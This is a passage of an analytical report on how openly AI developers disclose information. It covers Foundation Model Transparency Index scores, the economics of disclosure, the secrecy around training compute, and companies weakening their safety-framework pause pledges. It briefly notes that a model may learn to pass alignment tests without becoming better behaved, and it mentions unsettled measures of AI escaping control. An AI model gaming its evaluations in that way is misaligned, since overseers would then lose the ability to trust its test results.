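Nobody has published scores for the 2025 reports under the 2024 rules, so it is unclear how the nine companies would have scored on the old questions. The six-point fall could come entirely from harder questions, or easier rules could have concealed a larger fall. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that several changes may have contributed to the decline. They also compare individual answers on the nine unchanged indicators, which is better evidence than the averages.

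The rise in 2024 also needs careful interpretation, because the method changed. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, kept the original 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports, whereas in 2023 the researchers had searched for public information themselves. The average score rose by 21 points, and information that companies newly disclosed during the process accounted for 14.2 points of the 2024 average.

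That was a gain because the public could now read the answers. AI21 Labs, for example, published its first model card for Jurassic-2, and its score rose by 50 points. But much of the gain depended on companies agreeing to take part. Stanford CRFM reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This decline doesn't depend on how any indicator was worded, although the researchers contacted a different set of companies in 2025.

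### Information that companies stopped disclosing

Several companies disclosed a fact about one flagship model and withheld the same fact about the next. These cases are the clearest evidence that disclosure has declined, because stricter scoring cannot explain them.

In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, and that it had trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It disclosed none of these in 2025. The question about data size had hardly changed. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) shows that the older version already required a figure to one significant digit, in units such as tokens. AI21 Labs still had the third-highest score in 2025, so even a company that is unusually open overall can become less open about particular subjects.

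OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025, when nine of the 13 companies did. It also disclosed less about how it enforces its rules. GPT-4's system card described reviewers, automated detection, warnings, suspensions and bans. The only enforcement described in o3's card was that the model could refuse image requests that might break OpenAI's policies.

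Meta's technical report on Llama 2 listed the kinds of behaviour the company wanted to restrict, including help with crime and unqualified medical advice. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and did not disclose similar information elsewhere. In 2024, Meta also disclosed that it trained on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it disclosed the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips. Meta wrote its own report for the index in both years and lost points on inputs, the model and its use, so its 29-point fall probably reflects a real change in how much it discloses.

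Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret because the company changed its flagship model and also stopped writing its own report. Its flagship in 2024 was Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and in 2025 it was Medium 3, a closed model. Mistral's score for inputs fell from 15 points to zero. The public did learn less about its flagship, but the scores do not separate the effect of the model change from that of Mistral's decision not to take part.

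### Which companies score higher

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses score highest on average. The four in the 2025 edition (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68. The seven with both a consumer app and a service for software developers average 30, and the two that Wan and colleagues class as consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, average 22.5.

One possible reason is that all four business sellers wrote their own reports. This does not explain the whole difference, because the other three companies that did so (Google, OpenAI and Meta) average only 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information, since a bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. IBM advertises its score, pointing out in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* that it beat the next-best model by 23 points. But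 this pattern rests on very few companies, and Amazon's 39 is slightly below the overall average.

Five companies in the Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety. Their scores are similar, all between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

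Some members make nearly the same choices about what to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two, one for the details of a program that pays people to find flaws and one for a policy on deleting users' data.

Developers of open-weight models average 50, compared with 35 for developers of closed models. Within the open group, IBM and AI21 Labs average 80.5, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta average 29.7. Without IBM, the open developers' average drops to 39, only four points above the closed developers' average.

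### Open weights without the data

In the 2025 index, most open-weight developers disclosed little about their training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one of the five points for training data properties, by disclosing the data's size. AI21 Labs earned none. IBM was the only company, open or closed, to release code for training and running its model.

Even IBM does not give the public its training data. It earned the point for outside access because an auditing firm, Schellman, could see the data while checking IBM's compliance with an international standard. IBM also published a list of its datasets, with links to the public ones, but some that it built internally are unavailable. A researcher could therefore reconstruct part of the training data, which is far more than most developers allow, but could not search all of it for a particular person's name.

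Mozilla found the same pattern in its 2026 review of open releases, but it also described an exception. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Releasing all of this may be easier for a public body than for a company worried about competitors and lawsuits.

### Objections to the Index

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company earns one point for publishing a log of changes and one point for disclosing its training compute. Most people would not consider these equally important. The researchers publish the score for every indicator in the index's repository, so readers who disagree with the equal weights can apply their own.

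Wan and colleagues give each company a percentage score on 15 major subjects. Averaging those percentages, so that every subject counts equally, hardly changes the ranking. Amazon moves ahead of Google, Meta moves ahead of DeepSeek, and xAI edges ahead of Midjourney. Counting only how companies acquire data, what the data contain and how much compute they use changes the ranking more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs still lead, but DeepSeek rises from eighth to fourth and Anthropic drops from fourth to ninth. The Index is therefore a reliable guide to the top three, but the order of the companies in the middle depends on which subjects the reader cares about.

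In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 on the Index, and those that did not averaged 25. Critics could also object, then, that the Index rewards companies for filling in forms. Wan and colleagues accept that effort has a large effect on the scores, but add that companies that decline to write reports may also be less open in general. To test this, they compared the two groups on six indicators that rely on evidence that must already be public, such as terms of use and downloadable weights. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

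The difference on those six indicators is proportionally much smaller than the overall one, which partly supports their explanation. The reports probably account for much of the overall difference. That matters to a reader who wants to know which company was more open before the researchers wrote to it, but it matters less if the aim is to make information public, since a company that fills in the form has disclosed something new.

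Companies may also learn to tailor their reports to the scoring. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In 2025 the researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the samples' format. This made the reports easier to compare, and IBM did supply specific facts. But a company that copies the format closely may score higher than one that discloses just as much in its own way.

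Another difficulty is that each participating company chose its own flagship model, in consultation with the researchers, who gave it guidance based on cost, ability and impact on society. Bommasani and colleagues admitted in 2024 that they could not confirm that a company had named its most significant model, and that it might choose its most transparent one instead. Flagships also differ greatly in scale. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything about a modest model for business customers, but it is weaker evidence that a company could do so for a far more expensive one.

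The main limitation is that the researchers score what companies disclose without checking whether it is true. They can multiply IBM's processor hours by its operations per hour and get the total it reported, but they have not seen its data centre records. IBM also reported that it had acquired no new human-generated data, which earned it three points, including one for the pay and conditions of data workers. Yet IBM lists Scale among its licensed data sources, and the scoring notes list Scale AI as a possible source of human-generated data. Both of IBM's answers can be true if it licensed existing data, but readers cannot tell from its report whether it did.

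Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure can help when outside experts, independent auditors and the people affected by a technology are able to act on it, but they do not claim that it is enough. This also applies to the Index's own disclosures. Stanford's AI centres have partnerships with IBM and Google, and Wan and colleagues disclose these and state that they did not affect the scores. Readers can check the scoring because the researchers publish each company's answers and the reason for every score.

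## Why developers withhold information

In theory, a company with a good product should disclose information about it. Buyers will assume the worst of a seller that discloses nothing, so every seller except the worst does better by disclosing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this argument in separate papers in 1981. It assumes that disclosure is free and that buyers can check what a seller tells them, which is often untrue of AI models.

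### Why silence should not last

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only students with 3.8 or more report their grades to employers. Employers will guess that a student who doesn't report has a 2.9, the average of everyone below 3.8, so a student with 3.5 gains by reporting too. Once everyone above 2.9 reports, the average among the rest drops to 2.45, and students between 2.45 and 2.9 also gain by reporting. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the student with the lowest grades has nothing to gain from reporting.

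Most leading developers publish few or no results on the shared tests of bias and safety, and businesses buy their models anyway. If buyers took a lack of published bias results as a sign that a model was the most biased available, banks and employers would avoid it, and its developer would soon publish the results unless they really were the worst.

### Adding a cost

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed how the argument changes if disclosure costs something. Suppose that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be, and that disclosing it costs c. Sellers whose quality is below some threshold T will stay silent. Buyers know this, so they pay a silent seller the average of everything from 0 to T, which is T/2. A seller exactly at the threshold ends up with the same amount either way:

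T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | What buyers pay a silent seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 5 | Sellers below 10 | 5 |
| 15 | Sellers below 30 | 15 |
| 40 | Sellers below 80 | 40 |
| 50 | Everyone | 50 |

If disclosure costs 15, a seller with a quality of 40 discloses it and keeps 25, which is more than the 15 it would get by staying silent. A seller with a quality of 20 would keep only 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent. If disclosure costs 50, even a perfect seller would gain nothing by disclosing.

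Silence is also weaker evidence of poor quality when disclosure costs more. A silent seller must be among the worst tenth if disclosure costs 5, but could be anywhere in the bottom four fifths if it costs 40. At the higher cost, a buyer who assumed the worst would usually be wrong.

Disclosure can be costly even when a company pays no fee. In Verrecchia's model, as Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)*, disclosure reduces the value of the company's own asset because the information is useful to others. An AI developer spends almost nothing to write a paragraph about a training method, but could lose a great deal if competitors read it.

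Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that it assumes every seller faces the same cost of disclosure. That assumption is a serious problem when the model is applied to AI, because the developer with the best training method loses the most by explaining it. In some later models, where good news can provoke a rival into harming the company that discloses it, only middling companies disclose. Because the best and worst companies both stay silent, a buyer can't conclude that a silent developer is hiding bad news.

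Sellers may stay silent even when disclosure is free if buyers don't know whether they have anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose a quarter of the sellers in the example have never measured their quality and cannot prove that they haven't. Sellers who have measured their quality at below about 33 will then stay silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from those who never measured it. Similarly, a developer that doesn't disclose a bad result on a bias test looks the same from outside as one that never ran the test. A list of the tests a developer ran would therefore help buyers even without the scores, because they could draw conclusions from any scores the developer withheld.

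### Trade secrets

The most familiar reason developers withhold information is that rivals can copy it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition, along with safety, as a reason for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method.

Companies in other industries also withhold information. Smith cites studies showing that firms often redact contracts they have to file with US regulators, and that managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and times. An AI company that won't say how many chips it used is not unusually secretive by these standards.

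In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), attributes recent gains in model capabilities mainly to better algorithms. If he is right, a clear description of one company's methods could save a competitor a great deal of computing power, so developers have good commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

Smith distinguishes between information that is specific to one company and information that applies to the whole market. Developers have more reason to hide the second kind, because competitors can use it. A developer that announces a cheap contract with a chip supplier may discourage its rivals, who can't get the same terms. But if it announces that a certain kind of training works much better than anyone expected, its rivals will try it too.

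However, the public can benefit when a company loses an advantage to a rival. If the rival copies a better defence against malicious webpages, for example, the rival's customers are safer. Competition explains why a company would keep such a method secret, but it does not show that secrecy benefits anyone else.

### Copyright

A developer that names the books in its training data makes it easier for their authors to sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The settled claims concerned pirated copies, so the problem was partly how Anthropic had acquired the books. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's questions about data sources cover this kind of information.

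That $1.5 billion settlement would ruin most small developers, but the largest can absorb it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the settlement equals about two weeks of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure.

Even a developer that expects to win in court may prefer not to be sued, because a lawsuit takes years and the other side can ask the court to order the company to hand over its records. Withholding information makes it harder for an author to know whether they have a case, though it does not protect the company once a court issues such an order.

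Copyright is a plausible reason for much, but not all, of the secrecy about training data, a subject on which companies score lower than on almost any other. The Index also scores companies on whether they disclose how much data they used and which languages it contained. Neither detail would give an author grounds to sue for copyright infringement, yet most companies withhold the language figures too. Lawyers may advise companies to disclose nothing about their data because that is simpler than deciding which details are harmless.

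### Help for attackers

Some information is dangerous to publish. If testers find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, the prompt should stay private, as should any flaw in a safeguard that the developer has not yet fixed. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests lets developers withhold such details from publication if they show them to an independent body.

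Developers also have a reason to keep harmless test questions private. If the questions are on the internet, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model could then score well by repeating memorized answers. Keeping the test private avoids this, but readers then have to trust the developer's account of it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a related difficulty with alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Companies report scores on these tests, but outsiders often can't tell whether training made the model better behaved or just taught it to do well on the tests. Publishing the questions could make that problem worse for later models, but disclosing how the company trained the model would help outsiders judge the current scores.

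The security argument for withholding information is strongest for specific prompts, flaws and instructions. It is much weaker for the rest of a safety report, because an attacker gains little from knowing how many questions a test had or how many times the testers ran it.

### Claims that buyers cannot check

Unravelling depends on buyers believing what sellers disclose. Smith's model assumes that disclosures are truthful, perhaps because an auditor checks them or because a company that lies could be sued. Developers have no equivalent of a student's official transcript to back up most of their safety claims.

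Suppose one developer spends six months testing its model for dangerous behaviour and another spends an afternoon. Both can write that they tested extensively. A buyer who can't tell which developer did more will discount both claims, so the careful developer gets little credit for its work and has less reason to describe it.

Cotra argues that a lack of auditors is only part of the problem. Companies rarely make claims about risk in a standard form that someone could prove or disprove, and researchers have not settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test as described, but the result won't reassure a well-informed buyer if nobody knows what it means. More disclosure is still useful, since researchers can't improve methods they haven't seen.

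### Buyers who do not ask

Buyers also have to notice that information is missing. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman with a chart that makes one furnace look cheaper over its lifetime. A suspicious buyer would ask what the chart leaves out. In the example with quality from 0 to 100, if no buyer wonders what a silent seller is leaving out, they all assume average quality and pay 50. Every seller with quality below 50 then stays silent, even if disclosure is free.

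Many people who use AI models probably choose one without checking what its developer discloses. Someone who wants help with a letter does not compare developers' energy use first, and may not know that the figure exists. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years, during which the average transparency score never rose above 58 out of 100. This growth is only weak evidence that users don't care about transparency, because they may have found no model that was both as capable and more open.

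Business customers seem to ask for more information, since companies that sell mainly to businesses have the highest transparency scores. *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the software company Salesforce's view that reporting on AI governance can help a company compete. The claim makes sense for a company whose customers have compliance departments, though Salesforce has an interest in making it.

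Wan and colleagues do not expect market pressure to improve disclosure on many of the subjects developers disclose least about. They seem right about data labellers' working conditions and the carbon emissions from training. These matter mainly to people other than the buyer, so even a well-informed buyer might not pay more for a model whose developer discloses them.

### Staff time

Good documentation takes time from people who understand the model, and they are busiest just before a release. If a competitor is about to launch, a developer may decide to postpone the system card. The delay in publishing several cards in 2025 fits this explanation but does not prove it.

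A lack of time does not justify leaving information out permanently. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes a review of five public summaries of training data. Four met the standard in the EU's AI Act, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss AI project's Apertus, which received top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi did not meet the standard. These open projects may have had less to fear from competitors and lawsuits, but they had far fewer people than the largest developers.

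Developers do not always put the race first. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that they had slowed part of their training to improve safety. A company that can slow its training can also wait a few days for its documentation.

### The case of training compute

Training compute is useful for comparing these explanations because a developer already knows the figure and could publish it in one line. The figure contains no copyrighted material and no instructions for an attacker.

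Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argued in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies should have to publish this information. The article appeared on 7 December 2026 on Our World in Data, a site that explains research on global problems. They pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently promised to be "extremely transparent" and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that the public deserved to know what was going on.

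Their main argument is that compute figures would help people predict how quickly AI will improve. Models get better partly because companies use more compute and partly because researchers find better methods. More compute requires chips, power plants and data centres, which take years to build. Better methods face fewer physical limits, so if they produce most of the progress, governments may have much less time to react. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't reliably tell how much of the progress comes from each.

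Outsiders can now only estimate most training computation figures. The research group Epoch AI tracks more than 3,700 models, and its estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*. If the estimate is 10²⁶ operations, the true figure might be anywhere from about 3×10²⁴ to 3×10²⁷. Ritchie adds that half of the models have no estimate, and that no company has reported a figure for any of the leading models on their timeline.

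Three days before that call, Anthropic had released some information of this kind. Kaplan wrote that outside estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported.

Kaplan gave an upper limit for most of the models, but no figure for each one. This was useful, but it fell well short of what Ritchie and her co-authors wanted. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the limit reportedly includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more. Readers therefore still can't find out how much compute went into Fable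 5.1.

Anthropic has released information about training compute piecemeal before. According to Willison (2025), it told an outside writer in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic evidently considered some facts about compute acceptable to share, but it chose when to share them and how precisely.

Kaplan's post also shows how one company's disclosure can prompt another's. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. Radar Digital notes that the two companies measured loss on different data, so the trends are not directly comparable. Both companies published voluntarily, and Kaplan acknowledged that such data is rarely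 shared.

### Whether the secrecy about compute is reasonable

Developers have a reason to withhold how much compute a model used. A rival that knows this figure and how well the model performs can estimate how efficient the developer's methods are. If the figure is surprisingly low, the rival learns that better methods exist and may assign more researchers to finding them.

A low compute figure could also help people with harmful aims. backslashN worries that some plans to slow AI development rely on monitoring only the largest computing clusters. If leading models need less compute than outsiders thought, someone might be able to train a dangerous model on an unmonitored cluster. But that risk is also a strong reason to share the figure with governments and the people designing those plans, who may otherwise rely on estimates that are far too high.

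Neither concern seems strong enough to justify permanent secrecy. The figure doesn't reveal the methods, and Kaplan has already told rivals that frontier models can need less compute than they thought. A company could also round the number or publish it six months after release, when it would be less useful to competitors. Ritchie says companies already have to know the figure for regulatory reporting and could publish it by the end of the day.

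The claim would also be easier to check than most claims about safety. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* points out that an outside party, such as the company that rents out the computers, can verify compute use without disclosing proprietary details. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute among activities such as research and serving customers, and that an independent auditor check the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of the company's compute allocation in September 2026, but such a breakdown does not give the total for any one model.

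A single total for training compute would have limits. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that training a model to reason can improve it far more per operation than the first stage of training does. For OpenAI's o1, reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's first stage of training. Two models with the same total could therefore have very different abilities. Companies may also count operations differently. These are good reasons to publish the compute used in each stage and explain the calculation, but they don't justify withholding the figures.

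### Which secrets are justified

Trade secrets and security justify withholding some information, such as detailed training methods, the exact mixture of training data, model weights in some cases, and prompts that defeat a safeguard. The risk of copyright claims also gives a company a good self-interested reason to stay silent, but the public has no obvious interest in helping it avoid a valid claim.

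Developers also withhold many things that are hard to justify keeping secret on any of these grounds. For the 2024 edition of the Index, researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If those facts had been valuable secrets, the companies would not have released them just because academics asked.

**Labour conditions.** Knowing how much data labellers are paid would not help an attacker. A competitor might use the information to hire the same workers, but it could also get it by asking them. The instructions that companies give these workers are more sensitive, since they may reveal how a developer trains its model and wants it to behave. A company can keep the instructions private and still publish the workers' pay, hours and countries. Wan and colleagues report that several developers used the 2024 Index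 to clarify that they used no human labour to create training data. This looks like the beginning of unravelling, because the companies with a simple answer gave it. Those that still withhold information about labour are more likely to be avoiding embarrassment than protecting themselves from competitors.

The best argument for keeping energy use secret is that anyone who knows it and the type of chip can estimate the training compute. If companies can reasonably publish compute, this objection mostly disappears. In 2024, AI21 Labs published both its compute (6×10²³ operations) and its energy use (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours). It also reported carbon emissions of between 2 and 300 tonnes, a range too wide to be much use in judging the environmental impact. A useful disclosure would also need the data centre's location and electricity source, or at least a narrower emissions estimate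 based on them.

**Evaluation methods.** Developers should withhold dangerous questions and answers, and they have good reason to withhold some harmless ones to keep them out of future training data. They can still disclose the other details that STREAM calls for, such as who marked the answers. Publishing these details may expose a weak test to criticism, which hurts the developer but helps everyone who has to decide whether to rely on the result.

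## Safety promises and whether they are kept

A safety framework contains a developer's promises about dangers that its models may not pose yet, whereas a system card covers an existing model. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

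### How a safety framework is meant to work

Frameworks consist of if-then commitments. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for how much help is too much, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and someone at the company decides whether they are good enough to go ahead. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does.

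Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The table shows the policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons at each step.

| Step | What the policy provides | Where judgement or an exception enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Developing a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Anthropic chooses which dangers to list. In February 2026 it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons without explaining why. |
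| Threshold | A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Nobody can measure this directly, and Anthropic revised the definition in May 2026. |
| Test | Anthropic evaluates the model and publishes its reasoning | The policy names no particular test or pass mark. |
| Safeguard | Existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, extended to more uses | Security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves is only a recommendation to the whole industry. |
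| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Both work for Anthropic. The board and an oversight trust must approve only if the case relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' models. |

Deciding whether a model is below this threshold depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 put the model below it "with some uncertainty". When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

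If Anthropic decided that its next model had crossed the threshold of replacing rare weapons experts, it would have to extend its protections and share what it knew about the threat with policymakers, but it would not have to delay the release. Its commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines by a different threshold, the automation of AI research. Anthropic could release the model without the stronger security it recommends for such models and still comply with its policy. It promises only to "strongly consider" a pause in cases like this.

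Some flexibility in safety promises is sensible. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024 because a fixed test can miss a new danger or exaggerate an old one. But outsiders can't tell when a company is ignoring a threshold that only the company can interpret.

Other developers' frameworks have similar gaps, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades developers on safety. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds but no procedure that links crossing one to a release decision.

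### The 2023 commitments to the White House

Before most frameworks existed, companies made broader promises to the US government. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

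The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%.

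| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Publishing reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find flaws | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

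The score for labelling is high partly because many of the companies make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight that do averaged 84%, still higher than the score for any other commitment. Most of these companies belong to the same industry group on labelling standards, which may have made this promise easier to keep.

Wang and colleagues give two different figures for protecting model weights because they score Palantir inconsistently. In the text, they list it among the companies with no points, but in their table they give it full marks. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

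A low score on protecting model weights is weak evidence of poor security. Describing defences in detail may help thieves, and only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything. The 53% therefore measures how much evidence the companies made public, and the share of promises they kept could be considerably higher.

All 16 companies publicly reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Companies had explicitly agreed to publish those evaluations for significant new models, so this is the closest the study comes to showing that companies broke their promises. However, some of the other 11 may have had little to report, because several signatories largely don't develop models.

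Several commitments were too vague to test properly. For example, the companies agreed to work on "protecting children". Meta earned the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The White House had not specified what would count as success or set up a way to monitor progress.

Companies sometimes claimed credit that the researchers did not give them. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people to find security flaws, but it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic takes a more useful approach by publishing a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done to meet it. Readers can see which action is supposed to fulfil which promise, even if they disagree with Anthropic's account.

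### The 2024 commitments in Seoul

In May 2024, a partly different group of 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

It is easy to check whether companies kept their promise to publish safety frameworks. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic. Even if all 12 had signed in Seoul, at least four signatories still had no comparable framework a year after the deadline. One is Zhipu, a Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, which had not published a framework as of July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

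Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published and updated frameworks, so most of the signatories with leading models kept this part of the agreement. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require such documents from some developers.

It is much harder to tell whether companies are keeping the promise not to develop or deploy models that are too risky. Each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can revise them later.

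### Pledges to pause

A pledge to pause is the most demanding part of a framework because a company that pauses can lose ground to its competitors. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which stated that the company's system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic later described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, issued on 24 February 2026, dropped that language.

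Three other developers have also retreated from such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's research, told Krishan (2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*) that OpenAI had attached conditions similar to Anthropic's, while Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely".

| Developer | Earlier pledge | Position by July 2026 |
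| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | Will delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing any model whose risk is still "critical" after safeguards | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put work on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reaches a threshold before safeguards are ready | No unilateral pledge to pause |
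| Meta | 2025: stop developing a model that poses a critical risk | No unilateral pledge to pause |

"Voided" may overstate the change at Google DeepMind, since its first framework already allowed other precautions instead of a pause. The institute is also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that several of its graders share those concerns.

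Anthropic's old pledge had exceptions too. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this exception, which was in a footnote, made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, but that many people thought the pledge was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

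Anthropic's current policy commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

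Anthropic does not commit to delay if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, a situation it considers likely enough to prepare for. A pause would hurt the company most in that situation, so the pledge now mainly covers cases in which keeping it would do the company relatively little harm.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all three made their support conditional on developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

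### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. One executive said in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

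Anthropic also had practical reasons for changing its policy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous for that. US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards in the old policy. The research organisation RAND says the highest security level it defines for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

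Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They initially disliked the rewrite but later viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for a company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it won't keep.

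They also point out that a real pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that it might have pushed governments to act. A report that honestly describes the risk as unacceptable but justifies the release anyway would not have the same effect.

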